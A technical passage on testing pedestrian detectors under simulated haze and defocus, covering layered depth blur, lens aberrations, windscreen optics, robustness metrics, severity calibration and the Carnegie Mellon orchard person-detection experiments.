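Long lenses are different because the disc grows with the square of the focal length. Sahin designed a 19.2 mm lens for recognising traffic signs at 200 metres. With an f-number of 2 and 2.25 µm pixels, its hyperfocal distance is 82 metres, and even when focused there it is sharp only from 41 metres onward. If its focus slipped to 20 metres, a person at that distance would be perfectly sharp, but the disc would be 1.4 pixels wide at 30 metres, 2.7 at 60 and 3.7 at 200. Using one disc size for the whole image would therefore be wrong for this lens over most of the range in which a car needs to find people.

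With short lenses, distance also matters for objects very close to the car. When the 6 mm lens is focused at 1 metre, each point on a person at 2 metres blurs into a disc half as wide as the limit. This is unlikely to affect detection, because a person that close would be about 1,700 pixels tall. Defocus matters more for cracks and dirt on the windscreen. When the lens is focused at 10 metres, each point of a crack 5 centimetres in front of the lens spreads over about 130 pixels.

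In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2026) accounted for focus when they added cracks to street images. They blurred the crack to simulate a camera focused on the street, and blurred the street to simulate one focused on the glass. On KITTI, average precision for pedestrians fell from 25.6% to 17.8% with simulated cracks but rose to 69.7% with photographed ones. The detection results are hard to interpret because a crack should not make people that much easier to find, so something else in the comparison probably caused the rise.

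### Blurring in layers

If the blur should vary with distance, the program needs a depth map. Pezzementi and colleagues introduced a defocus test that uses stereo data for depth. Kar and colleagues compute defocus in layers, which means cutting the scene into slices by distance, blurring each slice separately, and stacking the slices again.

The program first calculates the disc for every pixel. It doesn't need to convert depth to slanting distance, as it does for haze, because an ideal thin lens focuses on a flat plane and d in the formula is the depth along the camera's axis. The program then sorts the pixels into layers, for example so that disc widths within a layer differ by no more than half a pixel. For the long lens focused at 20 metres, everything farther away fits into about nine layers. Objects nearer than the focus need their own layers, even where their discs are the same width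 as those of objects beyond it, because they hide what is behind them.

For each layer, the program makes an image that contains only that layer's pixels and is black elsewhere. It also makes a mask that is 1 inside the layer and 0 outside, and blurs both with the layer's disc. It starts with the farthest layer and places each nearer one on top:

new image = blurred layer + (1 − blurred mask) × image so far.

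In the middle of a person, the mask is still 1 after blurring, so the person hides the wall. At the outline it is about 0.5, so the person and the wall mix about equally. More than the disc's radius outside the outline, it is 0, so only the wall shows. As with haze, the program has to undo the gamma encoding first and restore it at the end.

The layers keep the outlines accurate. A simpler program would replace each pixel with the average of its neighbours, using the disc for that pixel's own distance. Suppose a person in a dark coat of brightness 0.2 stands in focus in front of a distant wall of brightness 0.5, and the wall's disc is 4 pixels wide. On the wall, one pixel from the coat, about a fifth of the disc falls on the coat, so the average is 0.44 instead of 0.50. This smears the coat into the background as a dark fringe. In a real camera, the edge of the coat would be sharp and the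 wall next to it would not pick up any of its colour.

The same shortcut also fails in the opposite case, when the wall is in focus and the person is not. Light from the coat should spread over the wall, but the wall's pixels have tiny discs, so they receive almost no light from neighbouring pixels. The person is then blurred inside but has a sharp outline. Because a detector may rely mainly on the outline, such an image could make it look better than it is.

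The wall's layer has a hole where the person blocked the camera's view. The hole is black, and blurring would spread the black into the visible wall. The program therefore has to fill the hole before blurring, for example with colours from the wall on either side. The filling is a guess, but only a strip about half a disc wide affects the final image.

Small errors in the depth map have little effect on the blur. The disc size and the stereo disparity both depend on 1/d, so an error of one pixel in matching the two views changes the disc by the same amount at every distance. For a lens focused at 20 metres whose disc approaches 4.1 pixels at large distances, the change would be 0.17 pixels, given the Cityscapes cameras' spacing and the focal length of 2,200 pixels assumed earlier. Larger errors at a person's outline are still a problem because they put part of the person in the wrong layer.

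Blurring an image in depth layers can be unrealistic for a car camera. The program by Kar and colleagues picks a near or far part of the scene at random to keep sharp and blurs the rest, which they compare to the effect of a large lens opening. At street distances, a 6 mm car lens cannot produce a sharp pedestrian in front of a visibly blurred background, so a simple uniform disc is closer to the real fault than a depth-aware augmentation with an arbitrary focus. Computing time is not a good reason to avoid layers, since the program took 0.87 seconds to process 128 small images on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform blur.

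### Gaussian, disc and real lens blur

A lens spreads the light from one point into a pattern called its point spread function, which testers represent in three ways. The disc is an approximation based on the geometry of the cone of light, and it is uniformly bright with a sharp edge. A Gaussian is brightest in the centre and fades gradually outward. It is easy to compute but does not match the cone. A pattern measured on a real camera, or calculated from its lens design, also includes the lens's other errors.

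Blurring with a disc affects fine detail differently from blurring with a Gaussian. A disc 6.5 pixels wide has the same overall spread as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.6 pixels. For stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, the disc leaves 38% of the contrast and the Gaussian 44%. For stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the Gaussian leaves 4% and the disc 13%, but the disc also swaps light and dark because it covers more of the neighbouring stripes than of the one at its centre. A detector could respond to this false pattern, which a test with Gaussian blur would never show.

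Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that a detector that handles Gaussian blur may still fail with real defocus or motion blur, even if the images look similar. They also found that the severity levels for "Gaussian Blur" in two toolkits were not comparable.

The blur from a real lens differs from a disc in other ways. Coma gives the image of a point a tail like a comet's, astigmatism stretches it in one direction, and trefoil makes it three-cornered. The blur pattern also changes from the centre of the image to the edge and differs between colours. *Learning to Autofocus* (2020) notes that the blur in smartphone cameras can have an irregular shape because of limits on cost and hardware.

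Müller and colleagues built OpticsBench in 2023 to test how much these shapes matter. They described the lens error with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of functions for how early or late light arrives at each point of the lens opening. A Fourier transform turns this error into a point spread function, which the program applies to the image separately for red, green and blue. They matched the size of each point spread function to the discs in Common Corruptions so that differences in the results would come mainly from shape.

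In 2025 experiments with image classifiers, the ranking under disc blur was only weakly related to the ranking under the other blur patterns. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil and 0.06 for coma, excluding models with special robustness training. These figures suggest that disc blur alone is a poor basis for choosing between similar models. They do not prove that the accuracies differ much, because classifiers with almost equal accuracy can change places after a very small change.

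Müller and colleagues also tested eight object detectors, all based on designs from 2022 or earlier, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Mean average precision fell from 46.8 to 25.7, averaged over the four OpticsBench patterns and five severities. Errors in naming the object about doubled, while errors in placing the box fell slightly. At the middle severity, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made the fewest naming errors with the plain disc and the most with astigmatism and coma, so testing them with the disc alone would have overstated their robustness. The shape of the blur made little difference for three of the other detectors, including the transformer-based DINO.

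The size of the fall in detection performance is less useful for predicting how detectors would perform in cars. In 2023, Müller and colleagues described the higher blur severities as an upper bound, since real lenses would usually blur an image less. They added that the blur could still be that severe for small objects such as pedestrians, which may be only tens of pixels in size.

For more realistic patterns, the 2025 study also used 100 photographic lens designs, chosen from 718 published ones to cover the whole range of quality. Müller and colleagues argue that the designs represent real lenses well because measured lenses differ from them only in manufacturing tolerances. This is reasonable for coma or astigmatism, which are partly built into the design, but less convincing for focus errors, because tolerances are one of their main causes.

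These collections also leave out the effect of object distance. The 2025 study assumes that every object is beyond the hyperfocal distance, and *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), a benchmark for programs that remove lens blur, places all objects at infinity and leaves other distances to future work. This is acceptable for a car lens with a short focal length, but for a longer one a tester would have to calculate or measure the pattern at several distances and use it in place of the disc in each layer. The best source of these patterns is probably a sample of the actual camera, with the sensor moved by a known amount.

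Defocus can even help if developers plan for it, because the blur depends on an object's distance and so provides information about that distance. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey, cites work by Chang and colleagues in which a lens optimised for this purpose improved 3D object detection on KITTI. Their program was trained on images with that blur, whereas a pedestrian detector behind a lens that has slipped out of focus has not been trained on the blur it receives.

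### The windscreen as part of the lens

A forward-facing camera often looks through the windscreen, so the glass is part of its optics, and the same windscreen can be good enough for one camera but poor for another. Suppose the glass has a refractive power of 0.05 dioptres, like very weak reading glasses. A camera focused at infinity would then focus at 20 metres. With the 6 mm lens, very distant objects would blur into a disc a third of a pixel wide, which is harmless. With Sahin's 19.2 mm lens, the disc would be 4.1 pixels wide.

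Heat can also deform the windscreen. Patke and Loya simulated this in *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield* and found significant changes in the camera's image quality. Testing the camera before it is installed in the car would not reveal these changes.

Manufacturers have traditionally checked windscreens by their refractive power, which *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) defines as the curvature of the light's wavefront along an axis. Current requirements limit the larger of the values for two perpendicular axes. This check can completely miss oblique astigmatism, in which the glass delays the light in proportion to x·y, where x and y are the positions along the two axes. The curvature is then zero along both axes but not along the diagonals, where the image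 is blurred. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) gives this error as an example of what the traditional measurement leaves out.

The other common measure is the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that remains for stripes of a given fineness. Suppliers of driver-assistance systems have begun to set requirements for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* finds this insufficient as well. Engineers can multiply the MTFs of two optical parts to get that of the whole system only if the parts are independent, and a windscreen and a lens are not. If the glass moves the focus nearer and the lens is set slightly too far, the two errors cancel, but multiplying the MTFs would predict a worse image than either part alone would give.

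The paper argues that nobody knows well enough which optical errors in windscreens matter to the programs that process images taken through them. It does not conclude that windscreens are generally too poor. Altered recordings can help because a tester can add one error at a time and run the same detector on each version. In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) also used the Zernike values for the optics as input to a program that corrects a network's confidence. The network's confidence then matched its accuracy better when the images were blurred. Their network labelled pixels, but a pedestrian detector's scores might benefit in the same way.

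### Noise and blur already in the recording

As with haze, the program alters noise that a real sensor would add only after the lens had blurred the scene. Blurring the recorded image smooths this noise along with the scene. A disc 6.5 pixels wide averages about 33 pixels. If the noise in each pixel were independent, this would reduce it to about a sixth, from 0.02 to 0.0035 on a scale where white is 1. The reduction is smaller in most recordings because the camera's processing and compression have already mixed the noise of neighbouring pixels.

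The missing noise probably makes people easier to detect, although a detector might also perform worse on images smoother than those it was trained on. Testers can correct for this by measuring the recording's noise and adding most of it back after blurring, matching the amount to each brightness level. Müller and colleagues did not model sensor noise, for simplicity. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* groups alterations by whether they occur before, in or after the sensor, but it lists both blur and noise under the sensor, so testers have to order the two correctly themselves.

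*Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, 2026) illustrates how a camera's exposure settings can produce defocus and strong noise together. Blurring a daytime recording adds the defocus but not the noise. This omission matters most in poor light.

Bright lamps cause a different error, because the recording stores everything above the sensor's maximum as white. Suppose a distant headlamp fills one pixel and is 50 times brighter than that maximum. A real lens with a blur disc 6.5 pixels wide would spread this light over about 33 pixels, and each would still be white. The program starts from the recorded maximum of 1, so each of the 33 pixels gets only 0.03. The white disc in the real image might hide a person beside the car, but the computed image would show only a faint grey spot.

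Blur already in the recording also sets a lower limit on the blur that can be tested. The squares of independent blur widths roughly add, so a recording with 1 pixel of blur has about 1.4 pixels after the program adds another 1 pixel. The original blur makes almost no difference when the program adds 6.5 pixels, but at low severities a tester who ignores it will understate how much blur the detector tolerated.

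The program also cannot make anything sharper. If Sahin's lens is focused at 82 metres, a person at 20 metres already has a blur disc of 3.1 pixels in the recording. A camera whose focus had slipped to 20 metres would show that person sharply and blur the people farther away. The program can add the distant blur, but the nearby person stays blurred.

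## Measuring what the alteration does to the detector

After running the detector on both versions of each image, the tester compares the results. The simplest way is to average over the whole test set, but the average doesn't show which people the detector missed only in the altered images, and it depends heavily on the strength of the alteration.

### The same people before and after

Because both versions show the same people, the tester can check whether the detector finds each person in both. For example, a detector might find 850 of 1,000 people in the clear images and 800 in the hazy ones. That net loss of 50 could mean that it missed 70 people it had found in the clear images but found 20 it had missed, perhaps because haze made the distant background paler and their dark coats stood out against it.

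Using the same people also makes the comparison more precise. With two separate groups of 1,000 people, the five-point rise in the miss rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. With one group, the standard error is about 0.9 points, because only the 90 people whose result changed add to the uncertainty.

Both figures treat each person as an independent observation, but people in the same image share the same light and haze. Estimating the uncertainty from whole images is safer. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) did this in *AegisBench*, which tested person detectors on drone images for search and rescue. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They then reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

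Comparing results on the clear and altered images also shows which misses the alteration caused. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, a study of crowded scenes, an altered image counts as a failure only if the detector does significantly worse on it than on the clear original. Without such a rule, people the detector also missed in the original would count as misses caused by the haze.

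Video can make a test seem much larger than it is, because images of the same person are not independent. A woman who waits at a kerb for three seconds appears in about 50 images from a camera that records 17 a second. Her size, clothes and background hardly change, so if haze hides her in one image, it probably hides her in most of them. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)·r, where m is the number of images per person and r is the correlation between the results in those images. With 20 people in 50 images each and a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 labelled boxes provide only as much information as about 22 independent ones. Comparing clear and altered versions doesn't fix this, because the alteration affects neighbouring images in the same way.

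The simplest solution is to use one image from each sequence. This is easy with BDD100K, the driving dataset that Michaelis and colleagues used to study real weather, because it has boxes only for the frame at the tenth second of each video. A tester who wants to keep every frame can estimate the uncertainty by drawing whole sequences at random instead of single images. Near-duplicates must also stay on the same side of the split between training and test images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore kept drone images that shared part of a filename in the same group.

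### Averages over alterations

Michaelis and colleagues summarise a detector's results in two figures. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average precision on altered images, averaged first over the severities of each alteration and then over the alterations. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the score on the clear images. In this invented example, two detectors face haze and defocus at three severities each:

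| | Clear | Haze | Defocus | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 | 36, 30, 18 | 32, 24, 10 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Detector B | 50 | 42, 33, 15 | 38, 26, 14 | 28 | 56% |

Detector B is better on the altered images, although it loses a larger share of its score. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and publish the clear score and rPC beside it, so that readers can tell a detector that is better in general from one that loses less. A detector that scores 10 on clear images and 9 on altered ones has an rPC of 90%, but it is too inaccurate to use in a car. The rPC can also rise even if the loss stays the same. In their tests on everyday photographs, one detector lost about 18 points with either of two internal networks, but its rPC was 50% with the weaker network and 57% with the stronger one.

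mPC gives every alteration the same weight, so a complete failure under one of them can lower it only slightly. Suppose a detector scores 40 on clear images and 30 under each of the benchmark's 15 alterations. Its rPC is 75%. If it scored zero in fog at every severity, its rPC would still be 70%.

Average precision can also fail to show a loss in detection, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If haze halved the score of every box, average precision would stay the same, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would no longer detect anyone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided this problem by choosing each detector's threshold once, on clear validation images, and keeping it for every alteration. They argue that an operator cannot retune the threshold mid-mission. Since a fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure, they also reported average precision.

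Neither figure shows which people were missed. If one detector loses 50 people beyond 60 metres and another loses 50 within 20 metres, their miss rates rise equally, but the second detector is far more dangerous. A tester with depth maps can sort the losses by distance with almost no extra work. It also helps to check whether the remaining boxes have moved. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared the boxes around people found in both versions and saw that most were still accurately placed. The main failure was therefore a missing box, which an operator can't notice because the detector's output looks the same as it would if nobody were there.

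### The false-positive cost of keeping a person

Pezzementi and colleagues expressed the detector's loss of an individual person in false positives per image. The tester first calculates the detector's false positives per image at each score threshold, then looks up the rate at the score of the box around the person in the altered image. A user would have to accept that many false positives per image to keep detecting the person.

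In an invented example, a man on a crossing scores 0.92 in the clear image and 0.35 in haze. The camera records 10 images a second, and the detector behaves as follows:

| Score threshold | False positives per image | False boxes over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.001 | one every 100 seconds |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | one every 10 seconds |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | one a second |
| 0.35 | 1 | ten a second |

With the haze added, detecting the man means accepting ten false boxes a second instead of one every 100 seconds, a thousandfold increase. A car could not brake for all of them. A program that follows boxes from image to image could discard many of the false ones because they appear only briefly, but it would have to keep the man's box.

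The number of false positives per image that must be accepted to detect a person is more useful than the fall in that person's score, because score scales differ between detectors. If nearly all of another detector's false boxes scored below 0.2, it could detect a man who scored 0.35 with almost no false positives. The share of people for whom this number is above 0.1 is the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, provided that both use the same set of false boxes. The measure therefore gives the same information as the usual miss-rate curve, but for each person separately.

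The tester has to decide whether to count false boxes in the clear images or in the altered ones. Haze probably lowers the scores of false boxes too, so counting them in the hazy images would give a lower count. That count is right for a car that recognises haze and lowers its threshold only then. A car with one threshold for all weather would also produce the extra false alarms on clear days, so the clear images are the better basis.

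Measuring low false-box rates requires many images. One false box in the 500 Cityscapes validation images is a rate of 0.002 per image, so that set cannot measure a rate of 0.001. At that rate, a tester would need about 10,000 images to see ten false boxes. Some people also have no matching box at any threshold, so the false-box rate needed to detect them is infinite and the rates have no useful average. It is better to report the median of these rates across people and the number of people with no matching box.

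### What a severity level means

Toolkits usually number their severities from 1 to 5, but the numbers only rank the settings of one alteration in one toolkit. Becker and colleagues applied 59 alterations from three families to 5,000 everyday photographs and measured how much each level changed the images. Level 3 had a barely measurable effect in some implementations and a severe one in others. At the same level, alterations designed to stress recognition programs generally reduced a detector's performance more than those designed for research on how people judge image quality.

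They used several measures of similarity to the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the differences between corresponding pixels, and a lower value means a stronger change. LPIPS compares patterns that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a higher value means a stronger change. For the uniform fog and defocus in Common Corruptions, they measured these averages:

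| Level | Fog, PSNR | Defocus, PSNR | Fog, LPIPS | Defocus, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 dB | 24.6 dB | 0.206 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 12.3 dB | 22.2 dB | 0.311 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 11.8 dB | 20.7 dB | 0.404 | 0.534 |

Even the weakest fog changes the image more than the strongest defocus when measured by PSNR, but defocus is the stronger alteration at every level when measured by LPIPS. This is probably because fog changes the brightness of large areas, while defocus removes edges and leaves plain surfaces almost unchanged. Making fog and defocus "equally severe" therefore requires choosing a measure first, and that choice can determine which alteration appears more harmful to the detector.

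Matching by similarity works better for two versions of the same effect, as when Kar and colleagues matched their depth-aware fog to the older uniform kind. Even then, similar images may not be equally difficult. In *AegisBench*, the strongest smoke and dust left nearly the same overall contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but on one of the two drone datasets, the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust. The dust is brown instead of grey, forms different patches and has coarse grain near the lens, and any of these could explain the gap. The comparison is not quite exact because Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured contrast on 20 images from the other dataset. Becker and colleagues use their measures to describe how much an image has changed and warn against using them to predict difficulty.

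Vinaykumar and Kamasani calibrated their levels more modestly. For each of nine alterations, they chose a quantity, such as contrast or average brightness, and checked that its mean over the 20 images moved steadily in the right direction from level 1 to level 3. Eight alterations passed. The ninth, rain, had no suitable image measure, so they defined its levels by the settings that produced it. The check shows that the levels are in the right order, but not that they are evenly spaced, and the levels do not correspond to particular real events.

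The smoke levels can also be expressed in physical terms. On average, the smoke lets through about 70%, 45% and 25% of the light from the scene. For a pedestrian 50 metres away in even haze, this corresponds to visibilities of about 420, 190 and 110 metres. A driver or a weather service can understand these distances without knowing how the toolkit defines "level 2".

Blur needs a different unit because its effect depends on its width relative to the size of the person. *AegisBench* scales motion blur to the size of the image, so at level 3 the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other, although most people in both datasets are of similar size in pixels. The same level can therefore blur a person over a distance greater than their height in one dataset and a much shorter distance in the other. For defocus, testers should report the width of the blur disc both in pixels and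 as a share of the person's height.

With a physical scale, the tester can plot the score against visibility or disc width. NRTK's developers consider a sudden drop in such a curve especially worrying, because a small change in conditions has a large effect there. A flat stretch at the bottom only means that the detector has already failed. If the curves of two detectors cross, the better choice depends on the conditions in which the car will drive. NRTK's developers also advise setting the acceptable loss before the test, so that the detector's developer can't choose a limit that it happens to meet.

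### When a person could not see the pedestrian either

At β = 0.06 per metre, a woman 50 metres away keeps 5% of her contrast. A human viewer might not find her in the image, so it is debatable whether a detector that misses her has failed. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed requiring robustness only to changes that would not affect a person's perception. They suggested finding the limit by increasing an alteration until, according to a formula for perceived image quality, it would affect a person.

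The test added random noise to one street image and ran the detector YOLO v4 on it. According to the formula, noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible, but at a variance of only 0.001 the detector already labelled a sign as a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original. That counts as a change too, because the rule requires a detector to return the same objects when a person would see no difference.

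In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) judged alterations by experiments with about 2,000 people instead of by the formula. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and had to say whether it contained a car. The researchers measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the limit where participants' accuracy became significantly worse than on the originals. Up to that limit, a program must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. They also set a separate limit up to which the program must keep giving the same answers. This consistency test needs no labels because it compares the program's answers with one another.

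The accuracy limit for defocus was 0.98, so participants could recognise cars through almost any blur in the experiment. The eight alterations did not include haze. The closest to it was a change of contrast, which had a limit of 0.77 for accuracy but only 0.28 for consistency.

These limits should not be applied directly to pedestrians, because deciding whether a photograph contains a car is much easier than finding a person 50 pixels tall in a busy street. On a second collection, with much smaller images, the contrast limit for accuracy fell to 0.63, and the researchers say that limits do not carry over between different kinds of images. A street version of the experiment should still be practical, since the 5,000 answers they collected for each alteration took only 1,000 seconds of viewing time in total.

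The statistical rule is also strict, because a program passes only if there is 95% confidence that it has lost no accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed the accuracy requirement for noise although its estimated loss was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A failure can therefore mean that the test was too small to rule out a loss.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that some networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness overall, and two exceeded it. None came close on images without fine detail, which defocus also removes. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers over the full range from no change to total loss of the image. They found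 a larger gap to human performance than benchmarks with fixed levels of alteration had suggested.

Human performance is a reasonable standard for comparing detectors but a poor one for deciding whether a car is safe, because the car must avoid a pedestrian even when no person could see them. A careful driver in dense fog slows down until they can stop within the distance they can see. With a one-second delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the car's detector reliably finds people only within 20 metres in a given fog, 50 km/h is too fast, even if a human driver could see no farther.

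Human eyesight may also be too lenient a standard for the detector. A coat and a wall that differ by three brightness steps out of 255 may look identical to a person, but a program can still tell them apart if the noise is low. Testers can avoid the dispute by reporting two figures, one for the pedestrians that human viewers could still find and one for all pedestrians. The first is fairer to the detector, and the second shows how much the rest of the car has to compensate for it.

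To slow down in time, the car must also detect when its camera is not capturing enough. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) proposes tests that include images on which failure is expected, such as those from a blocked sensor. A good program should mark the affected pixels as invalid, while a bad one is likely to report objects that are not there. A pedestrian detector that returns only boxes cannot pass such a test, because an empty list could mean either an empty street or an unusable image.

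### Grids, searches and combined effects

Most tests use a fixed grid of severities. A grid is easy to repeat and gives every detector the same images, but it shows only roughly where a detector fails. If a detector finds a man at β = 0.01 and misses him at 0.02, it could start missing him anywhere between visibilities of 300 and 150 metres. The tester can narrow this range by testing the middle value, then repeating the step in whichever half contains the change. After five of these extra runs, the β at which detection fails is known to within about 0.0003.

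This method assumes that the man does not reappear in thicker haze. But contrast can shrink and then grow again when the background is farther away than the person, as in the earlier examples of coats and walls. It therefore makes sense to run a coarse grid first and use the halving method only where the detector's result changes once.

When several settings vary at once, halving no longer works, but testers can use an optimisation program instead. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PROBE for detectors that find screws in laptops. PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image and varies the patch's position, size, softness and colour. In each round, it keeps and recombines the patches that most reduce the detector's confidence or box accuracy while changing the image as little as possible.

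In a comparison of PROBE with random search, each method had 20,000 attempts per run. Across three detectors, between 10% and 26% of PROBE's final patches caused a failure, compared with 1.5% to 10% for random search, and PROBE's successful patches were smaller. These percentages do not measure how often the detectors would fail in the workshop, because PROBE searched specifically for failures. Similarly, a search can find a pedestrian detector's weakest point but cannot measure how often it would miss pedestrians on a foggy morning.

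PROBE has not been tested on haze or pedestrians. A tester could adapt it by letting it vary β, airlight and focus distance while keeping the depth map fixed. If the program could also place patches freely around each person, it might find patterns that no weather would produce. The test would then resemble an adversarial attack, and its failures would be harder to connect with real driving.

Haze and defocus can also occur together, and the number of tests grows quickly with each added effect. With five severities plus "none", three effects give 6³ = 216 combinations and four give 1,296. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran only the tests with one or two effects and trained a second program on the results to predict the rest. This avoided 60% to 80% of the model runs, with an overall error below 7%. However, in the group where all three effects were at medium or high severity,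 the error reached 11 percentage points in the worst case. One of their five tasks used street images, but they varied scale, position, contrast and brightness rather than haze or defocus.

The simplest prediction assumes that haze and defocus act independently. If a detector still finds 80% of people in haze and 70% with defocus, it would find 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% with both. The true figure could be higher or lower. If both effects hide the same small, distant people, the detector could still find up to 70%. But if a person's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 under either effect alone, it might fall to 0.4 under both. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss that person only when the effects are combined.

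There is little reason to rely on a prediction for haze and defocus. Light passes through the haze before it reaches the lens, so the program adds the haze first and then the blur. Five severities of each make 25 combinations, or 12,500 images for the 500-image Cityscapes validation set. That is a third of the number that Michaelis and colleagues produced from the same images.

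## The Carnegie Mellon experiments on person detection

In 2018, Pezzementi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well person detectors work in the varied conditions of real use. They altered recorded images, using both simple, common effects such as blur and haze and defocus computed from stereo depth data, then ran several leading detectors of the time on the results. With both kinds of alteration, they found cases in which a barely perceptible change made detection collapse.

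### From faulty messages to altered images

The approach resembles an older way of testing software. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues describe Ballista, a tool that calls a program's functions with awkward values, such as the largest possible integer, and records crashes and hangs. Its successor, ASTAA, intercepts messages between the parts of a running robot and changes single values in them. Over five years, the researchers used ASTAA on 17 systems and found hundreds of bugs. Three of the 2018 study's eight authors also worked on this project.

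Adding haze to a recording follows the same pattern, because the tester changes one property of the input and keeps everything else the same. However, failure is harder to define. A robot must obey rules that a program can check, such as staying still while someone holds down the emergency stop. Koopman, who co-wrote both studies, pointed out in his talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that machine learning lacks such requirements. Nobody has written down what makes a group of pixels a person, so the tester has to compare the detector's output with labels or with its result for the unaltered image.

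### Orchards instead of streets

Pezzementi and colleagues do not name their footage in the abstract. They probably used their own orchard dataset, which three of them had helped publish a year earlier. It has the labelled stereo images that the new augmentations require, and its benchmark includes MS-CNN, the detector in the 2018 study's published examples. This evidence is circumstantial, but it would be unwise to assume the results apply to city streets.

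Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) made the dataset for farm machinery. According to NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, its driverless tractors had covered more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard but could not reliably detect people who were lying down or partly hidden by branches and weeds. Between 2013 and 2015, Pezzementi and colleagues therefore recorded people in apple and orange orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck. The people stood, crouched, walked, fell and lay on the ground. The benchmark has 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without any. Consecutive videos show the same person in the same outfit, so there are far fewer independent examples than images.

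The cameras were 20 centimetres apart and recorded 7.5 images a second at only 720 × 480 pixels. The low resolution matters for haze tests because it affects how far away a person of a given pixel height is. If the focal length was about 600 pixels, a standing person 50 pixels tall was about 20 metres away. In Cityscapes, with the focal length of 2,200 pixels assumed earlier, that person would be about 75 metres away. Haze with β = 0.02 per metre leaves the nearer person 67% of their contrast and the farther one 22%. A detector could therefore detect small people well in hazy orchard images and still miss people of the same pixel height in hazy street images.

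Defocus results should transfer more easily, because a tester can keep the ratio of blur disc width to the person's height the same in both kinds of recording.

The backgrounds also differ from those in images taken from a car. The researchers mounted the cameras at the front of the vehicle's roof and tilted them so that the top of the image was near the horizon. From 3 metres up, the line of sight past the waist of a worker 20 metres away reaches the ground only 10 metres behind them, so haze fades the worker and the ground by similar amounts. A camera behind a car's windscreen more often records people against distant buildings or sky, where haze can turn a dark coat into a silhouette or hide a pale one. The tilt also leaves little sky for a program to use in estimating the airlight.

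Orchard backgrounds are mostly green and brown, and Pezzementi and colleagues note that the colour of people's clothes often makes them easier to pick out there than in a city. Defocus blurs a red jacket's outline but leaves most of its area red, while haze also washes out the colour. A detector that relies on colour might therefore tolerate defocus better in an orchard than in a street. But branches and undergrowth often hide part of the person, leaving less for the detector to find once haze or defocus is added. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, still name bad weather and hidden objects as causes of detection errors and delays.

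Missing a person at long range also matters less for a slow tractor. At 10 km/h, with a one-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the tractor stops in about 4 metres. The car in the earlier example needed 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A detector that misses everyone beyond 15 metres might still be usable on the tractor, but it would be useless on the car at 50 km/h.

### The detectors before any alteration

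The orchard benchmark compares three detectors from research on street scenes with one that Pezzementi and colleagues built. MS-CNN, from 2016, uses a neural network to propose regions that might contain a person, then identifies which of them do. It draws its proposals from several resolutions, since detecting a person 50 pixels tall requires finer detail than detecting one 300 pixels tall. It also enlarges the network's internal maps, uses some of the area around each proposal, and is trained specifically on backgrounds that are easy to mistake for people.

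RPN+BF also starts with proposed regions but passes them to a large set of decision trees. DetectNet was a general-purpose detector that NVIDIA distributed. The researchers' own detector, Multiscale Foveal Context, takes in more of the surroundings. It did substantially better than the other three in the orchards, especially on small people, even though small people are more common in street datasets. The street detectors' strong results did not carry over directly to the orchards.

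Foliage and crouching workers complicate any comparison with streets. If a detector already struggles with them, its scores may be close to the threshold before the tester adds anything, and a slight blur can then push many scores below it. The same detector might score further above the threshold in a clear street. But haze could also lower its scores more in street images, because haze and distance together remove more contrast from small people there.

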